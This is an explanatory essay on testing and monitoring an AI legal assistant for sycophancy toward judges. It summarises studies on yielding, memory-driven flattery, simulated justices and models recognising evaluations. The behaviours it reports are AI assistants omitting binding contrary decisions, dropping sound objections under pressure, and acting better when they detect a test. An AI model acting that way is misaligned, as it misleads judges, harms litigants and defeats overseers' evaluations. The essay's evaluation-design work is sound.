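Version A of the late claim would make a good test case. The record, the briefs and the law stay the same, and only the request changes. In one version, the judge asks whether the claim is late without giving an opinion. In another, the judge correctly plans to let the claim go ahead. In a third, the judge wrongly plans to dismiss it. The court also writes each request as if it came from a judge, a lawyer or a person without legal training, which makes nine versions of every case. The court gives each version to the assistant several times, always in a new session.

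If the assistant cites the higher court's decision when nobody has stated a view, but leaves it out when told that the judge plans to dismiss, the judge's view probably caused the omission. If it reports the decision to a layperson who wants a dismissal but not to a judge who wants one, it is deferring to rank. Stanford Law School recommends comparing the confidence, the authorities cited, the treatment of adverse law and the recommended action as well as the conclusions. All of these should stay the same when only the user's wishes change.

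An assistant may also give way to any claim it reads, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates this from deference to the user by having the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. A court could run a similar test by moving the mistaken view from the judge's message to a party's brief. If the assistant drops the decision just as often, instructing it to stand up to the judge won't solve the problem.

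### What to measure

| Measure | What the court counts |
|---|---|
| Omitted contrary authority | Answers that leave out a binding decision against the planned ruling |
| Objections to wrong views | Wrong views that the assistant clearly opposes |
| False alarms | Right views that the assistant opposes |
| Yielding | Sound objections that it drops when the judge objects without a reason |
| Correction | Wrong answers that it changes when someone supplies real authority |

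The court needs to count separately how often the assistant omits a contrary decision and how often it objects to the planned ruling, because it can cite a decision without making clear that the decision defeats the ruling. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on requests that contained a false statement and asked for study resources or academic papers. About 65% of the answers pushed back in some way, but often indirectly or alongside praise. The answers averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those contained the correction, so a reader could easily miss it.

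The researchers then showed some of these answers to 300 online participants. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 29% of the time after an indirect correction, compared with 47% after an explicit one. A judge reading a memo has more reason to pay attention, but a test should still count an objection only if a reader can tell within a few minutes which ruling it opposes and why.

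To measure yielding, the court first has to know whether the assistant can work out the answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions without any user opinion, then had the user press three times for a particular answer. With their reasoning features off, the models yielded on simple facts in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles that took many clues to check, they adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, but in 3.5% when they could. When two of the models took the test again with maximum reasoning, they never gave in on these puzzles.

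A court testing an assistant should include some cases that one plain sentence in a decision can settle and others that require the assistant to combine several provisions. If the court used only the first kind, the assistant could look firmer than it is. The court should also ask each question several times without pressure to see which answer the assistant usually reaches. An assistant that drops its usual answer under pressure needs more firmness, while one that follows the judge because it can't work out the law needs better legal reasoning.

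The wording of the pushback matters too. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with a standard script and twelve new wordings. On average, the models gave in 13 to 29 percentage points less often with the new wordings than with the script. Depending on the wording, one model gave in anywhere from 22 points less often to 8 points more often than with the script. A court that tested an assistant with a single sentence, such as "I don't think that case applies", would partly be measuring the effect of that sentence.

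Correction needs its own score because training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to correct its errors. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained a small Llama model to resist baseless pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained model yielded to such pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own errors about 50 points less often when given real evidence. A combined score can hide poor correction. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a model that scored 90% for firmness and correction combined on 800 medical questions, although it accepted only 60% of valid corrections.

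Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested whether seven assistants accepted correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones, and found that an assistant's willingness to change its answers did not by itself show that it could do both. The court should therefore offer the assistant both real authorities that settle the point and real authorities that don't apply to it. It should also vary who supplies them, because all four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected fewer errors when the evidence appeared as the user's own opinion than when the same text appeared as a reference note.

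### A scoring example

In a hypothetical test, a court runs each of 100 disputes twice, once with a judge whose view is wrong and once with a judge whose view is right. The assistant objects to 70 of the wrong views and 15 of the right ones. The judge then responds to each of the 70 sound objections by expressing doubt without giving a reason, and the assistant withdraws 25 of them. The table compares this assistant with two extreme ones.

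| | Objects to wrong views | Still objects after pushback | Objects to right views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant being tested | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| Assistant that always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant that always objects | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One simple score is the percentage of the judge's wrong views that the assistant opposes minus the percentage of right views it opposes. Before the judge pushes back, the tested assistant scores 70 − 15 = 55. If it keeps its 15 mistaken objections afterwards, it scores 45 − 15 = 30. It has dropped 25 of its 70 sound objections, or 36%, and leaves 55 of the judge's 100 errors unopposed instead of 30.

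An assistant that always agrees with the judge and one that always objects both score zero, because their behaviour doesn't depend on whether the judge is right. Each still looks perfect on some measures, so a vendor could make either look excellent by publishing only those. The assistant that always agrees raises no false alarms and has no sound objections to drop, while the one that always objects catches every error and never backs down.

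The court should also push back on the 15 mistaken objections. Suppose the assistant drops 5 of them and 25 of the 70 sound ones, about a third of each. The share of its objections that are sound is then 82% both before pushback (70 of 85) and after (45 of 55). A court that checked only this percentage would miss that the assistant had stopped opposing 25 errors. Dropping sound and mistaken objections at about the same rate also suggests that the assistant reacts to the judge's doubt without weighing it.

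The test makes the judge wrong half of the time, unlike real judges. If judges start out wrong in 15% of cases, as in the earlier invented example, the assistant would raise 105 sound objections and about 128 false alarms in 1,000 cases, so only 45% of its objections would be sound. On this realistic mix of cases, its overall accuracy would be 83%, lower than the 85% for the useless assistant that always agrees.

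With only 100 wrong views, the 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, and the 36% yielding rate has a wider one. A small difference between two vendors may be due to chance.

### What short tests miss

A test with only one round of pushback can make an unreliable assistant look safe, as the ICML 2026 study of legal questions also found. When Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra in conversations about stereotypes, it eventually gave in 20% of the time but never within five turns, so it would have scored perfectly on a five-turn test. Their simulated user adapted each objection to the model's last reply, which produced more failures than prepared scripts did. Yang and colleagues used fixed scripts, which may partly explain why their models held on to simple facts so well.

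Tang and colleagues also scored each reply from 4, for firmly rejecting the false claim, to 0, for asserting it. A reply scored 1 if it mostly supported the user and had buried or abandoned the correct position. A court could use a similar scale to catch an assistant that gradually stops mentioning a binding decision. The court should score every reply, because an assistant may concede and later return to the correct position, and the judge may act on the concession in between.

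Long tests need someone to play the judge, and a language model is the cheapest choice. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that a simulated user can object at the wrong moments. Among real ChatGPT users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% after it agreed. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. The simulator objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

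A simulated judge like this would seldom push back on a correct answer, so it would be a poor test of whether an assistant gives in under pressure. Two Claude simulators responded more like real users when challenged, although they objected far more often overall. None of the models was playing a judge, so before relying on any simulator, a court should compare its replies with those of a few real judges.

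### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests start with an empty conversation, but a judge may use the same assistant for months. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges ask a chatbot their everyday questions for about two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's earlier conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

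| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With earlier conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Context often increased sycophancy, but not in every model. Memory profiles had a large effect, perhaps partly because they came with an instruction to personalise. Long conversations unrelated to the student also increased sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect does not depend on having information about the user. The study covered students' personal conflicts, which may invite more flattery than a dispute over a statute. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

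In a second experiment, two models explained political issues to the students. Their explanations moved closer to a student's own politics only when the model could infer those politics accurately. An assistant that has helped a judge with fifty motions to dismiss may be able to infer how the judge tends to rule. If so, the version of the test in which the judge states no view would not be neutral. A court should repeat its test cases with no conversation history, with an unrelated history of the same length, and with a history that shows a clear leaning. If the product has a memory feature, the court should run the tests with it on and off.

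### Simulated justices in moot courts

A moot court is a practice hearing in which lawyers answer questions from people playing judges. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models play individual US Supreme Court justices, using transcripts from 62 real cases. They built eight simulators, three of which could search the case files.

Human raters picked the more realistic of two questions, and four of the eight simulators won more of their comparisons than the real justices did. The simulated questions were more adversarial in tone than the real ones.

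The researchers then altered the advocate's last statement so that any attentive judge would object. When the advocate broke the rules of courtroom conduct, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When the advocate said something politically provocative or switched to arguing for the other side, every simulator objected less than 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy. Poor comprehension may also have contributed, since one model often confused which side an advocate represented. Either way, the simulators sounded tough but missed something that should have stopped the hearing. A judge's assistant could likewise criticise a draft's wording while ignoring the binding decision against it, so the court should not give the assistant credit for a critical tone.

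The moot-court researchers also planted ten kinds of flaw in the advocates' arguments. For seven kinds, the best models caught more than 80% of the flaws, but they all struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. A court could plant similar flaws in test briefs and report the results for each kind separately. The percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, because the models are old and questioning an advocate is a different job from advising a judge.

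### When the assistant recognises the test

An assistant might be more candid in a test than in chambers if it can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

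These results show only that models can recognise tests when asked. There is also some evidence that they look for tests unprompted and behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly remarked on being tested as its training progressed, and experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signals in every model it examined, but they did not always match what the model wrote, so an assistant may recognise a test without mentioning it.

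No published study appears to have examined whether legal assistants behave better when they recognise a test. They might, because "Are you sure?" is a standard question in sycophancy tests, and a model may have learned to stand by its answer when it recognises such a test. Matched cases do not solve the problem, since an assistant that recognised the test could behave well in all nine versions.

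A court can make its test harder to recognise by using the format of real chambers requests, with long records, routine errands and hurried phrasing. It can then show the assistant test transcripts mixed with real ones from chambers that agree to share them, and ask which are tests. The same assistant should have produced both sets, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript looked depended partly on which model wrote it. If the assistant can still pick out the tests, the court should treat a good score as showing the best behaviour it can expect.

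### Who decides the right answer

All of these scores depend on knowing when the judge is wrong. The safest approach is to use only settled law, where a statute or binding decision gives an answer that anyone can check and a vendor can hardly dispute. Molfetta and colleagues did this by building their questions from official records of how European laws repeal and amend one another. But a test restricted to settled law leaves out version B and most disputes over how a rule applies to facts. An assistant could pass it and still, where the law is open, tell a judge that a ruling is legally wrong when the assistant merely prefers a different one.

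An expert panel can extend the test to harder questions, but experts disagree. Parikh (2026) ran into this problem in *Conduct Under Pressure*, even though the task needed no legal knowledge. Three people labelled how models responded to pressure in fifty conversations, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After one of them ruled on the disputed labels, the figure rose to 0.79, but Parikh cautions that this largely measures one person's consistency. A court should therefore publish how closely its panel members agreed before they had any discussion.

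The panel's disagreement can be useful. If five experts work separately and all reach the same answer, the court can use that answer to score the assistant's objections. If they split three to two, the court can treat the question as unsettled and count any claim that the judge is plainly wrong as a false alarm, whichever side the assistant takes. The court then has to decide only whether the assistant described the state of the law accurately, not who is right.

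Later reversals on appeal have the same weaknesses in testing as in training data, and they arrive slowly. They are more useful for checking an assistant once it is in use, if reviewers ask whether the authority that led to the reversal was available at the time.

The court should report the results for settled and disputed questions separately. An assistant that did very well on settled questions could have a good average even if it habitually overstated its case on disputed ones.

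### Testing the judge and the assistant together

Even a candid assistant may not improve rulings, because the judge may ignore good objections or accept bad ones. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving working judges legal memos with planted errors, and the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan did not use any.

In such a trial, judges would decide mock motions from realistic briefs. For each motion, the organisers would prepare an accurate memo and a flawed one that leads to the opposite result, for example by omitting a binding decision or misstating its holding. They would randomly choose whether a judge received the accurate memo, the flawed one or neither. The judge would record a provisional ruling after reading the briefs and a final one after reading the memo.

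| | Accurate memo | Flawed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's first view is right | Does the judge keep it? | Does the judge resist the memo? |
| Judge's first view is wrong | Does the judge change it? | Does the judge find the error that both have made? |

The rulings made without a memo would show how often judges err on their own, a comparison that the trial with 44 physicians lacked. The bottom-right cell of the table, where the assistant confirms a judge's mistake, matters most for sycophancy. If judges check memos that contradict them but skim those that agree, most of their undetected errors will be in that cell.

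Recording a first view may change how judges use a memo, so some judges should give only a final ruling. The organisers also have to warn judges that some memos contain errors, which will probably make them more careful than usual. The trial would then underestimate how often flawed memos mislead judges in ordinary work. To persuade judges to volunteer, the organisers should not share individual judges' results with court leaders or the public. They should never plant errors in real cases, where a mistake could harm the parties.

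### Monitoring after adoption

A vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. In Parikh's tests of 60 models, newer ones generally gave in to pressure less often, but a particular update may not be an improvement. The court should keep some test cases secret, run them after each update and at regular intervals, and compare the results with the original scores, none of which requires information from any judge.

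Real use can reveal problems that test cases miss, but the conversations contain judges' private deliberations. Software inside the court's own system could extract a few facts from each conversation and pass on only totals:

- how many objections the assistant raised, and whether each rested on binding or persuasive authority;
- how many it withdrew, and whether a new authority or fact preceded the withdrawal;
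- how many citations failed an automatic check;
- how often it corrected its own earlier answer.

The totals should not contain names, case numbers or text. They should combine enough chambers that nobody can work out which judge they describe. This may be impossible in a small court. They should also leave out how often judges accept objections, since that figure could create the same pressure to conform as a deviation alert.

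The most useful warning sign is the assistant withdrawing objections without any new authority or fact. If these withdrawals rise from 10% to 30% of objections after an update, the assistant has probably become more willing to yield, and the court can investigate with its secret cases. Reviewers can't tell from the totals whether an objection was right, or how many objections the assistant should have raised but didn't. To find those missed objections, they would have to research a sample of closed cases again, using the public filings and rulings. They wouldn't need to read anything the judge wrote to the assistant.
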